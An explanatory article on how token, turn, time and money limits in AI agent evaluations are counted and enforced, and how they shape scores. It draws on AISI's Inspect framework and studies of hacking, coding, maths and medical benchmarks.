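# Token, time and retry limits in AI agent evaluations

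## Why evaluations limit what an agent may spend

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model can call a tool, such as a file editor or a web browser, receive the result, and act again. Developers, companies and government institutes evaluate agents by setting them tasks and checking the results, such as whether repaired software passes its tests or whether a refund was recorded in the database. Some agents finish in a few minutes, but others run for hours without getting anywhere, so evaluators limit the tokens, money, turns, time or attempts an agent may use. (Tokens are the small pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that language models read and write.) The limit keeps the cost of the evaluation under control, but it also changes the score, sometimes by a lot, so readers need to know the limit to interpret the score.

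### The agent loop on one small task

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* points out, so it needs another program, called a harness or scaffold, to do those things. The harness runs the agent loop, supplies the tools, enforces the limits and records the result.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a small coding task. The agent must fix a login page that lets people in when the password field is empty. Two tests check that the repaired page rejects both an empty password and a missing one.

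A run is one attempt at the task, from first prompt to stop. For example, the harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a description of the bug. The model responds with a request to read the login code. The harness reads the file, adds the request and the file's text to the history, and sends the whole history back. A turn is one model response and the tool calls it triggers. On the second turn, the model requests an edit that rejects empty passwords. On the third, it requests a test run, and one test fails because a missing password still gets through. The model requests another edit on turn four and another test run on turn five. On turn six, it writes a closing message without requesting a tool, which the harness treats as the end of the run. The tests then check the code, regardless of what the model wrote in its closing message.

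Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The limits are part of the harness, so they are also part of what is being tested. For scoring purposes, a model allowed 20 turns is a different agent from the same model allowed 200.

### Why cost grows faster than length

In the simplest and very common kind of harness, each turn re-sends everything that came before. Say that the fixed prompt (instructions, tool list, task) is p tokens long and that each turn adds d new tokens of model output and tool results. The first turn then sends p tokens, the second p + d, the third p + 2d, and so on. Over n turns the input adds up to

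np + dn(n − 1)/2

tokens. With p = 2,000 and d = 1,500, the numbers come out as follows.

| Turns | Tokens in the last prompt | Input tokens over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9,500 | 34,500 |
| 50 | 75,500 | about 1.94 million |
| 100 | 150,500 | about 7.63 million |

Doubling a run from 50 turns to 100 nearly quadruples its input. Quadrupling a limit on total tokens (all input, output and reasoning tokens, with re-sent text counted every time) therefore allows only about twice as many turns.

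Measured runs roughly follow this pattern. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents explored Street View images, and each step added an image and some text to the history. For Gemini 3 Flash on the object-finding tasks, the median input rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth, and a median run used 649,000 input tokens. With those two endpoints, the formula gives about 674,000 tokens for a full 40-step run. This is close to the measured figure, though the median run may not have lasted 40 steps.

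Coding agents show what this does to a bill. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, in a harness that carried the full history forward. A task took on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, mostly because of input. (They call the growth of the input "exponential". The mechanism they describe gives a square, which is bad enough.)

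With prompt caching, a provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. This lowers the price of repeated input but not the token count. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists re-read input for Claude Opus 5.5 at a twentieth of the normal rate and still includes it in total input. At those prices, the input of the 100-turn run costs about $2.25 instead of $30.50, provided each turn comes before the cache expires.

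This growth comes from how the harness builds the prompt, not from language models themselves. Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, derives the same square growth and compares it with a harness that holds every prompt to a fixed size, where the total grows only in proportion to the number of turns. He works for a company that sells such a system, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes one such harness, which writes a new prompt each turn from the original question, a plan and a short record of the steps so far.

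Long runs need something like it anyway, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The numbers in the middle column of the table eventually reach that maximum. A harness can stay within it by compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary, but the summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

### How a limit can mislead

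If the harness had allowed the login repair only three turns, the tests would have failed on a half-repaired page, and the agent would have scored zero, the same as a model with no idea what was wrong. Statisticians would call the stopped run censored, meaning that it ended before the agent had either succeeded or given up, so its eventual outcome is unknown. Scoring it as a failure treats running out of budget as being unable to do the task.

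GeoGuesser Bench gives an agent 40 steps, plus one last turn in which the harness prompts it for an answer, and a run with no answer scores zero. Claude Fable 5 tied for first among 23 models at naming places and at finding objects. Another task uses 42 rounds from professional GeoGuessr play, in which the agent has to give the coordinates of its starting point. Fable 5 came eleventh on this task, partly because, as Mao and colleagues report, it used up its steps in 15 of the rounds. If all 15 scored zero, it averaged about 4,390 points out of 5,000 on the other 27, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8's leading score of 4,352.

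Fable 5's eleventh place at geolocation is a poor description of what happened, but the results don't show that it would have won with more steps. The rounds it finished may have been the easy ones. The harness also prompted it for a guess at the end, when any guess would have scored above zero, so some of the shortfall came from not committing to an answer, and a looser limit might not fix that.

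METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. The guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit of the model, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. METR asks evaluators to repair every spurious failure that turns up in testing. Running out of budget looks spurious whenever a higher limit would have let the agent finish, but evaluators can't tell from a stopped run whether it would have, so they have to pay for a longer run to find out.

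In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular explain that earlier models tended to lose track of their work and stall, so raising their budgets mostly just added cost. According to AISI, this changed for frontier models on hacking tasks around November 2025, when new models began to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

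The main reason not to set a very high limit is that stuck agents don't reliably stop. Bai and colleagues compared the 100 tasks that all eight of their models failed with the 230 that all eight solved, and found that the models generally used more tokens on the failed tasks. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. In the most expensive runs, agents also tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. But at $10 a run, an evaluation of 100 tasks with ten runs each costs $10,000 per model, and a good part of that can go on agents that went wrong in the first hour.

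Scores also stop being comparable when the limit differs between runs. This happens if one model gets 100 turns and the next gets 60, or if a clock-time limit is applied to one batch of runs on a quiet night and to another on a busy afternoon. The effect is harder to notice because identical runs vary in what they spend anyway. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same task four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a much smaller spread of 1.34 times when it re-ran identical coding tasks. Thirtyfold differences are probably rare, and differences of twofold or less are probably ordinary. Even so, a limit close to what a typical run needs will stop some runs and not others by chance, and a small change in that limit can shift a score even when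 the model stays the same.

### Three questions behind one score

How much each of these errors matters depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. People use the same kind of number to answer at least three different questions, often without saying which one.

An evaluation meant to find the most a model can do should set its limit high enough that raising it further would not change the score. If the score is still rising when the runs stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts it.

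This question matters most when somebody compares the score with a danger threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or government would demand stronger safeguards. If an agent doesn't know its limit, stopping it early can only remove successes, so any resulting error makes the model look safer than it is. People who might misuse the model are also not bound by the evaluator's limit. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A threshold could easily lie between those success rates. METR's early protocol for dangerous-capability tests (2024) made the budget part of the procedure. Evaluators first elicit capabilities on practice tasks, then run each test task with a token budget that suits it.

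If an agent's success rate keeps rising slightly each time its budget doubles, no affordable limit will show the most it can do. The evaluator then has to ask something like "what can it do with as much as a determined attacker would spend?" and justify a figure for that amount.

A limit can be part of what an evaluation measures. A company choosing a help desk agent needs to know what the agent can do within the money and time the company is willing to spend, not the most it could do without limits. One of Anthropic's examples is a support agent that must settle a refund within ten turns. An agent that would have settled it on turn 40 rightly fails, because the customer would have left long before then. In this kind of evaluation, it would be fair to count Fable 5's unfinished rounds against it.

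A useful measure is cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number that succeeded. If 100 runs cost $10 each and 40 succeed, the cost per success is $25. A limit that is far too loose makes this figure unnecessarily high, because failed runs continue for longer and cost more.

Some evaluations set a limit to compare two models under equal conditions. The limit can be modest, but it has to be the same for both models, and the evaluator has to choose whether to equalize tokens, money or turns. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. An equal token limit would stop those two models more often, which is fair if the reader cares about token use but misleading if the reader takes the result as a ranking of skill. The models may also rank differently at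 another limit because, according to AISI, newer models tend to gain more from a higher limit than older ones.

In a hypothetical example, model A solves 30% of a set of tasks within 2 million tokens and 35% within 50 million, while model B solves 20% within 2 million and 50% within 50 million. Model A is the better choice for a buyer who will pay for only 2 million tokens per task, and model B is better for someone with a hard problem and a large budget. If the danger threshold is solving 40% of the tasks, an evaluator who stops every run at 2 million tokens will clear both models, but one who allows 50 million will not clear B.

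## How tokens, turns, time and money are counted, and what happens at the limit

A limit defines what is counted, the maximum allowed, and what happens when an agent reaches it. Two evaluations with the same maximum can count different things: one harness may count every token the model reads, while another counts only the tokens it writes. They can also treat an agent that reaches the limit differently, with one scoring whatever the agent has produced and the other recording a failure.

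Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, has separate limits for tokens, money, turns, messages, clock time and working time.

### What each meter counts

A token limit in Inspect counts total tokens by default, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. The evaluator can instead count only output tokens, which include reasoning tokens (text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers). The evaluator can also use a formula, such as a tenth of the input tokens (including cached tokens) plus all of the output tokens.

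A money limit depends on prices as well as tokens. Inspect requires the evaluator to enter four prices for each model, for ordinary input, output, cache writes and cache reads, and raises an error if any model lacks them. AISI's example lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 for output, $2.50 for cache writes and $0.10 for cache reads. In the same example, GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much for ordinary input and output, so without caching a dollar buys 20 times as many tokens.

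The choice of meter makes a large difference on a long run. The run in the earlier example has a fixed prompt of 2,000 tokens and adds 1,500 tokens per turn. If the model writes 500 of those 1,500 and tools return the rest, the run would reach various limits as follows at the Sonnet 5.5 prices.

| Limit | Turn on which the run reaches it |
|---|---|
| 500,000 total tokens | 25 |
| 500,000 tokens, counting input at a tenth | 78 |
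| 500,000 output tokens | 1,000 (with compaction to keep it going) |
| $2 without prompt caching | 35 |
| $2 with prompt caching | 116 |

The last two rows also show how the same $2 limit can allow fewer turns. If the model service is so slow that the cache expires between turns, the agent pays full price for its history again. A price rise also reduces the number of turns.

Unlike a turn limit, a message limit counts every message in the conversation, including the opening prompt and each tool result. If a conversation opens with two messages and the limit is 30, an agent that makes one tool call per turn adds two messages each turn and gets 14 turns. An agent that makes three calls per turn adds four messages each turn, so it gets only seven turns but makes 21 tool calls, compared with 14 for the first agent.

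Clock time is all the time between start and stop. Working time leaves out waiting, such as queueing for a connection to the model, pausing before a retry, or holding a tool call until a person approves it. If a model service rejects requests for six minutes, an agent with a limit of 15 minutes of clock time has nine minutes left to work, while an agent with a limit of 15 minutes of working time still has all 15.

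Working time is harder to measure, though. Programs that the agent started in the background may keep running during a wait, and Inspect doesn't count that time, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators always to set a clock limit too, such as 30 minutes for a run with a 10-minute working limit. Inspect can also overcount working time, because some providers don't report how long a request took, and Inspect then counts retries inside the provider's software as work.

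An evaluator also has to decide which models' usage counts toward a limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave each run a budget that covered the tested model's total tokens but not those of the separate models that judged its answers. This is reasonable, since the judges are part of the evaluator's setup, not the agent. Inspect similarly excludes models that monitor the agent or approve its tool calls, although the time they take still counts toward the limit on clock time. Their cost does appear in the usage report, so a run's reported cost can exceed its limit even when the limit worked correctly.

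Sub-agents (helpers to which the main agent hands part of the task) are part of the agent, and Inspect counts their tokens towards the limit of the run that started them. When a harness uses a provider's own compaction service, the call uses tokens and costs money but doesn't count as a turn.

### A limit on one response inside a limit on the run

Harnesses also limit single model calls. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* lists several such limits, including on tokens in one response, reasoning tokens (for Claude models) and the seconds a request may take. Inspect's names are easy to mix up, because `max_tokens` limits one response and `token_limit` limits the whole run. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues limited both runs and calls, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per run and 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

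In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that too tight a limit on each response can cut a run short. Their agents do synthetic office work, such as looking through records to decide whether to escalate an overdue case. Each response may contain up to 1,024 tokens, and each run may use up to 128,000, including re-sent and cached input. A response that hits the 1,024-token cap ends the run immediately.

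In successful runs, the median response was 152 tokens long and 99% of responses had no more than 476, well under the cap of 1,024. These figures exclude unsuccessful runs, where the cap may have cut responses short. Many providers count reasoning towards the cap, so a model that reasons at length can use up all 1,024 tokens before it has called a tool. Because other providers count differently, the same cap leaves some models more room than others.

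Xu and colleagues lengthened the menu of tools shown to the agent from 8 to 128 while keeping the tasks the same. Across 21 configurations (a model together with its provider and harness settings), the success rate fell by 12.3 percentage points. The response cap, rather than confusion over the longer menu, may explain part of this drop. The share of runs that ended at the cap rose from 1.6% to 13.6%, and 391 of the 411 cut-off runs with the long menu ended before the agent had called any tool. In the nine configurations where the provider reported reasoning tokens separately, 70% of the cut-off first responses to the long menu contained only reasoning, though most of those responses came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

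Xu and colleagues tested how much of the loss came from the cap by running the six configurations that hit it most often at both 1,024 and 16,384 tokens per response. The lower cap cut short between 31% and 70% of each configuration's long-menu runs, and the long menu lowered the success rate by 43.7 points. The higher cap cut short no more than 1.4%, and the loss was 2.7 points. For these models, most of the loss with long tool menus came from having too few tokens for reasoning.

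A smaller test with four times the original cap would have suggested that the cap didn't matter, because the loss only fell from 23.6 points to 21.3. But the two models in that test that were prone to hitting the cap still hit it in 20% to 25% of their long-menu runs. An evaluator who raises a limit and sees no change may not have raised it far enough. The cap doesn't explain every loss, though, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the long menu and hit the cap in fewer than 1% of those runs.

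The 128,000-token limit on each run also affected the results. Agents succeeded on 85% of tasks that needed 14 tool calls and on none that needed 30. On the 30-call tasks, 69 of 80 runs went over the token budget, and the median run made only 20 calls. On a second set of 30-call tasks, Xu and colleagues had an ordinary program follow the trail of records and make nearly all the calls. The success rate was 96.6%, and each run used about 21,000 tokens. The budget was large enough for the tasks themselves but too small for an agent that re-sent its growing history at every turn.

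Of the 3,725 failed runs that the benchmark graded exactly, 91.5% ended at one of the harness's limits and only 5.5% ended with a wrong conclusion. The first figure is high partly because the harness allowed only two tool calls more than the task's minimum and stopped a run early once the agent could no longer succeed within that allowance. Even so, failure labels can mislead when runs end at a limit. The grader recorded 849 failures as failures to select the right tools, but the agents in those runs had made no tool calls, and 838 of the runs had ended at the response cap.

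### How Inspect stops a run

Limits in Inspect can apply to a whole run, to one agent within it or to a block of the harness's code, and they nest. If a run has a limit of 500,000 tokens and a sub-agent within it has a limit of 200,000, every token the sub-agent uses counts against both. Turn and money limits work the same way, but Inspect checks only the innermost message limit. A higher message limit on an inner block therefore overrides a lower outer one until the block finishes.

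When a sub-agent reaches its own limit, the result depends on how the evaluator connected it. If the main agent called it as a tool, the main agent receives a message about the limit and continues. If the evaluator made it a step of the evaluation, the whole run stops. If the harness's own code started it, that code receives the error and can handle it.

Most of the checks are "cooperative", the term used in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, meaning that the code that uses tokens or spends money has to run the check itself. Inspect does this as part of its model calls. But the full size of a call isn't known until the response arrives, so a run just below its limit can start another call and end up above it. In the example run, the first 24 turns use 474,000 tokens and the 25th uses 38,500, for a total of 512,500, which is 2.5% over a limit of 500,000.

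The overshoot can be much larger late in a long run, when a single call may send nearly a full context window. If several sub-agents work in parallel, each may have a call under way when the run reaches its limit. Runs in Xu and colleagues' harness also went slightly over, with a median of 132,392 tokens on the 30-call tasks against a limit of 128,000.

UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a tighter check from 6 October. Inspect now blocks a model call if the run has reached its token or money limit, even if it has not exceeded it. A run that is one token below its token limit can still make a large call.

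When a run reaches its clock time limit, Inspect cancels whatever the run is doing without waiting for a call to finish, so it may cut off a half-written response. It checks working time only at intervals, such as when the agent calls the model, so a long command can take a run past the working time limit.

Evaluators can also limit the time for each command so that a single one can't use up the whole run. In AISI's example, each shell command can take up to 3 minutes of a 15-minute run. In their interactive benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues ended any tool call that lasted more than 180 seconds and returned an error to the model, which could then try something else.

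### What to do with a run that reached its limit

When a run hits a limit, Inspect scores the work as it stands. AISI warns that the result will nearly always be "incorrect", but this depends on what the scorer checks. If the harness had stopped the login repair right after the second edit, and that edit was right, the repair would have passed, because its scorer tests the code. A scorer that checks the closing message for an answer would have found none, because the agent would not have written that message yet.

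McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers in a run, so there is often an answer to score when the budget runs out. They counted a run as solved if any submission was correct, which gives an agent credit even if it can't tell which of its answers is best. When they instead counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, the solve rate fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

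A harness can also count every run that reaches the limit as a failure. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to build a predictive model from a table of data and write its predictions to a file. The harness checked and scored the file afterwards, outside the time limit. If an agent ran over by more than a small grace period, the harness marked the run as a timeout even if a submission file existed. This rule makes sense when meeting the deadline is part of the task, but it discards useful evidence when the evaluation is meant to test whether the agent can build a good model at all.

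Timeouts in TML-bench lower a model's success rate but not its main score, which Pinchuk reports as the median of the first five successful runs. Two models can have the same median even if one of them times out half the time, so a reader who wants a reliable agent needs both numbers.

The evaluator can also warn the agent and ask for a final answer, as GeoGuesser Bench does with an extra turn after step 40. The evaluator has to reserve enough budget for that turn. Code running in Inspect can check how much of a run's limit remains and use that to warn the agent. But an agent that knows its budget may plan differently from the start, for instance by settling for a simpler solution, so its score isn't directly comparable with that of an agent stopped without notice.

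Finally, the evaluator can mark the run as missing and leave it out or repeat it. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single model call lasted 90 minutes. This is sensible if the cause was probably the service and not the agent. Leaving out or repeating runs that used up their token budget would be a mistake, because stuck agents tend to use more tokens, and the model would look better than it is.

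These choices can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It finishes four correctly and three incorrectly, and reaches the limit on the other three. In one of those three, the agent has already produced a correct solution but hasn't stopped working.

| Rule at the limit | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score the work as it stands | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Count a failure | 4 of 10 | 40% |
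| Warn the agent and ask for a final answer | 5 to 7 of 10 | 50% to 70% |
| Mark as missing and leave out | 4 of 7 | 57% |

(The third row assumes that the agent doesn't spoil the correct solution on its last turn.)

### Why the units don't convert cleanly

Comparing evaluations that limit different things requires converting turns or minutes into tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues had to do to show how far their budgets exceeded usual practice. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task. Evaluators usually limit SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, to between 50 and 250 turns. Neither leaderboard gives a token limit.

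McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to estimate how many tokens the usual time and turn limits are equivalent to. They counted the tokens each run had used by the point where the usual limit would have applied, averaged the totals for each model, and took the median across models. The estimates were roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench's time limits and 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro's turn limits.

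Dividing these figures shows that the number of tokens per turn or per minute varies with the limit. SWE-Bench Pro runs average about 9,500 tokens per allowed turn under the 50-turn limit and 64,000 under the 250-turn limit, as one might expect when each turn re-sends a growing history. On Terminal-Bench, the rate falls from about 100,000 tokens per allowed minute under the shortest time limit to 37,000 under the longest. Runs that finish early or spend a long time waiting for a program would lower the rate under the longest limit.

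The estimates also depend on the six models that McFadyen and colleagues used, all with high reasoning effort. A faster model service processes more tokens per minute, and a wordier model uses more tokens per turn, so a median across models will be too high for some and too low for others. McFadyen and colleagues use the estimates only as reference points, and the estimates can't support much more than that.

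Two token limits may not be comparable, because one may count only output tokens and the other total tokens. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, usually comes with a limit of up to 64,000 output tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues treat as 64,000 total tokens. The difference is small for a single answer to a short question but can be very large for an agent. In the example run, 64,000 output tokens would allow 128 turns and about 12.5 million total tokens.

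A time limit can't be converted into tokens, even roughly, without token records. Pinchuk's run logs contained no token counts, so we can't tell from them how many tokens any of the ten models used in 240 seconds. A harness can easily avoid this problem by recording tokens, turns, time and cost for every run, whichever of them it limits.

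## Token limits and the success rate

An evaluator could measure how a token limit changes a score by running the same agent with limits of 2 million, 5 million and 10 million tokens and comparing the results. It takes fewer tokens to run the agent only at the 10 million limit and record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. The evaluator can use these records to draw a success curve, which shows the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count.

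### How to build a success curve

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a limit of 10 million tokens. It succeeds in three runs, after 800,000, 3 million and 7 million tokens. In the fourth run it gives up after 2 million tokens, and in the fifth it is still working when the harness stops it at 10 million. With a limit of 1 million tokens, only one of the five runs would have succeeded, so the success rate at that limit is 20%. It rises to 40% at 3 million and to 60% at 7 million.

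McFadyen and colleagues write this as a formula. If run i ends with a score of sᵢ and first reaches that score after κᵢ tokens, then its own curve is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the success curve is the mean of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. On a pass/fail task, sᵢ is 1 or 0. On a task with partial credit, sᵢ is the score of the best answer in the run, and the run counts as zero until the agent submits that answer, even if it had one nearly as good much earlier. This makes the curve too low at small limits.

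One long run can stand in for a shorter one because an agent that doesn't know its limit has no reason to behave differently before reaching it. Its first 2 million tokens are the same sort of work whether the harness will stop it at 2 million or at 50 million. This breaks down if the agent knows its budget and paces itself. An agent with 50 million tokens might start by reading a whole codebase, while the same agent with 2 million would go straight for the likeliest fix. If the evaluator cuts the long run off at 2 million, it will look worse than a real run with that limit. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used this kind of replay on security agents and didn't tell the agents about their money or token budgets. (The agents did know that they could make only a few calls to certain expensive tools.)

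The replay also misses anything the harness does only near the limit, such as warning the agent and asking for a final answer. It normally counts a success only once the agent submits an answer. It would therefore fail a correct repair that the agent hadn't submitted by the limit, even if a real evaluation would score the unsubmitted work and pass it.

A curve built this way can never fall, because a run that has succeeded once is always counted as a success from then on. If the agent later replaces a good answer with a bad one, as models often did on HealthBench, the curve doesn't show it.

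A replay also can't show what would have happened beyond the original limit. Kassianik and colleagues compared full runs on a set of hacking tasks with the same runs cut off at $0.80. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the extra money appeared to add nothing, but only because the original runs had a limit of $0.75. Kassianik and colleagues point this out, but a reader who saw only the result could easily conclude that a larger budget doesn't help the model.

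### Hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens

In their March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million total tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's harness used compaction, and Irregular did something similar.

Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't solve. Both older and newer models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more.

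AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million would gain about 5.4 points per doubling. It would need another 50 million tokens per run to gain the next 5.4 points, and another 100 million for the 5.4 after that.

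AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. The 8% counts tasks, and a task that an agent solves once in ten tries may fall on either side of 10 million tokens by luck. With more runs, agents would probably have solved some of those tasks earlier. AISI also tested tasks in only one field and couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness.

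### The same test in other fields

McFadyen and colleagues then tried large budgets on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They tested three successive releases from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of these runs the harness reported accurately whether each answer was correct (oracle feedback), and in the other five it only acknowledged the answer. The five benchmarks contained 398 tasks in total, which made nearly 24,000 runs.

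They also reused AISI's results on two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to seven. AISI had tested ten models on the first, a suite of 71 separate tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. It had tested five models on the second, The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a limit of up to 100 million tokens.

In the main experiment, the harness compacted the history whenever it grew past 130,000 tokens. Even so, turns late in a run use many tokens. At 100,000 tokens per turn, raising a token limit from 5 million to 10 million allows only 50 more turns.

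The table gives the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual limit to the study's limit. Where published evaluations use a range of limits, the gain is measured from the top of the range. The last column, which isn't from the paper, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits, so that small and large increases in the limit can be compared.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
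|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the limits on the two software benchmarks beyond the usual range would improve success rates little. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the study nearly doubled the limit, the success rate had almost stopped rising. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was small only because the study's limit was just 1.4 times the top of the usual range. The success rate there was still rising nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath.

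The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 tasks, so 11.7 points equals about one and a half tasks. The gain also varied a lot between models (11.7 ± 11.0 points). The tasks are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from extra tokens was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without. Agents used much of the extra budget to submit more short answers to the same question, which was scored as correct if any answer was right. The extra tokens therefore allowed more guesses as well as more thought, so someone who needs a single answer would not get the whole gain.

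Scores on HealthBench barely changed even though the token limit rose more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. HealthBench gives the agent no tools, and an agent has no good way to check whether its medical advice is missing something. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but HealthBench also differs from the other benchmarks in its type of task and scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking.

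### Why another AISI figure is so much larger

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI draws on the same research and reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks. This looks hard to square with gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the two software benchmarks, but the starting points are different. The 25% is measured from 1 million tokens. The smaller figures are measured from 7.3 million and 16 million, by which point most of the rise has already happened. (AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% means percentage points or a proportional increase.)

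For Terminal-Bench, 1 million tokens is arguably the fairer starting point. Its usual range of budgets corresponds to time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and the median limit is 15 minutes. Most tasks therefore get a budget much nearer the bottom of the range, and the gain of 1.3 points understates how much looser limits would raise the published scores.

The same difference explains AISI's remark that Terminal-Bench scores keep improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. The study's budget of 10 million tokens is about ten times the low end of the usual range.

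For mathematics and academic tasks, AISI reports a gain of about 22% over a similar range of token limits. Any such figure needs to be given with the lowest and highest limits in the range.

### Do newer models gain more everywhere?

AISI's blog generalises the finding from the hacking tasks, claiming that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra tokens. The detailed results support this on only some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rises once the model has begun to succeed. They tested whether newer models had steeper curves using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of models and is 1 if the newer model always has the steeper curve and 0 if the pairs split evenly.

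The correlation was 0.94 on the suite of hacking tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. On SWE-Bench Pro it was 0.20, and on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench it was close to zero. Six models form 15 pairs, so a correlation of 0.60 means 12 pairs were in the expected order and 3 weren't. The FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench results are therefore suggestive, but only the hacking result, which covers ten models, is strong.

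Newer models reached higher scores at the largest budget on nearly every benchmark. To explain this, McFadyen and colleagues separately measured how many tasks a model could solve in at least two runs, how often it solved those tasks, and how many output tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and they solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used fewer output tokens on four of the six. The progress came mostly from being able to do more, and less from doing the same work with fewer tokens. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, though it had not yet published that analysis.

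An evaluator who tests every new model at the same small token limit may therefore underestimate progress. The size of the underestimate depends on the benchmark, and on HealthBench it would have been close to zero.

### Testing whether the curve has flattened

To decide whether a curve is still rising at the limit, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the limit with the success rate at half the limit:

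g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the success rate in percentage points and cap is the limit. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, turns the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If an agent solves 60% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 61% within 10 million, g is 1/0.30, or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million would add more than 3 points, although the curve can look flat when doubling the limit adds only one.

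They count a curve as having flattened if g is below 1. By this test, the curves of all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the suite of hacking tasks were still rising at the limit. On HealthBench, all six curves had flattened before the usual limit of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models flattened first, and the later models mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no curve had flattened by the usual limit of 64,000 tokens, but without feedback, five of the six flattened before 5 million.

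On The Last Ones, two of the five models had stopped improving with more tokens, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got as far as it could, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A plateau shows that more tokens have stopped helping under that harness, but not whether the model is weak or has nearly finished the benchmark.

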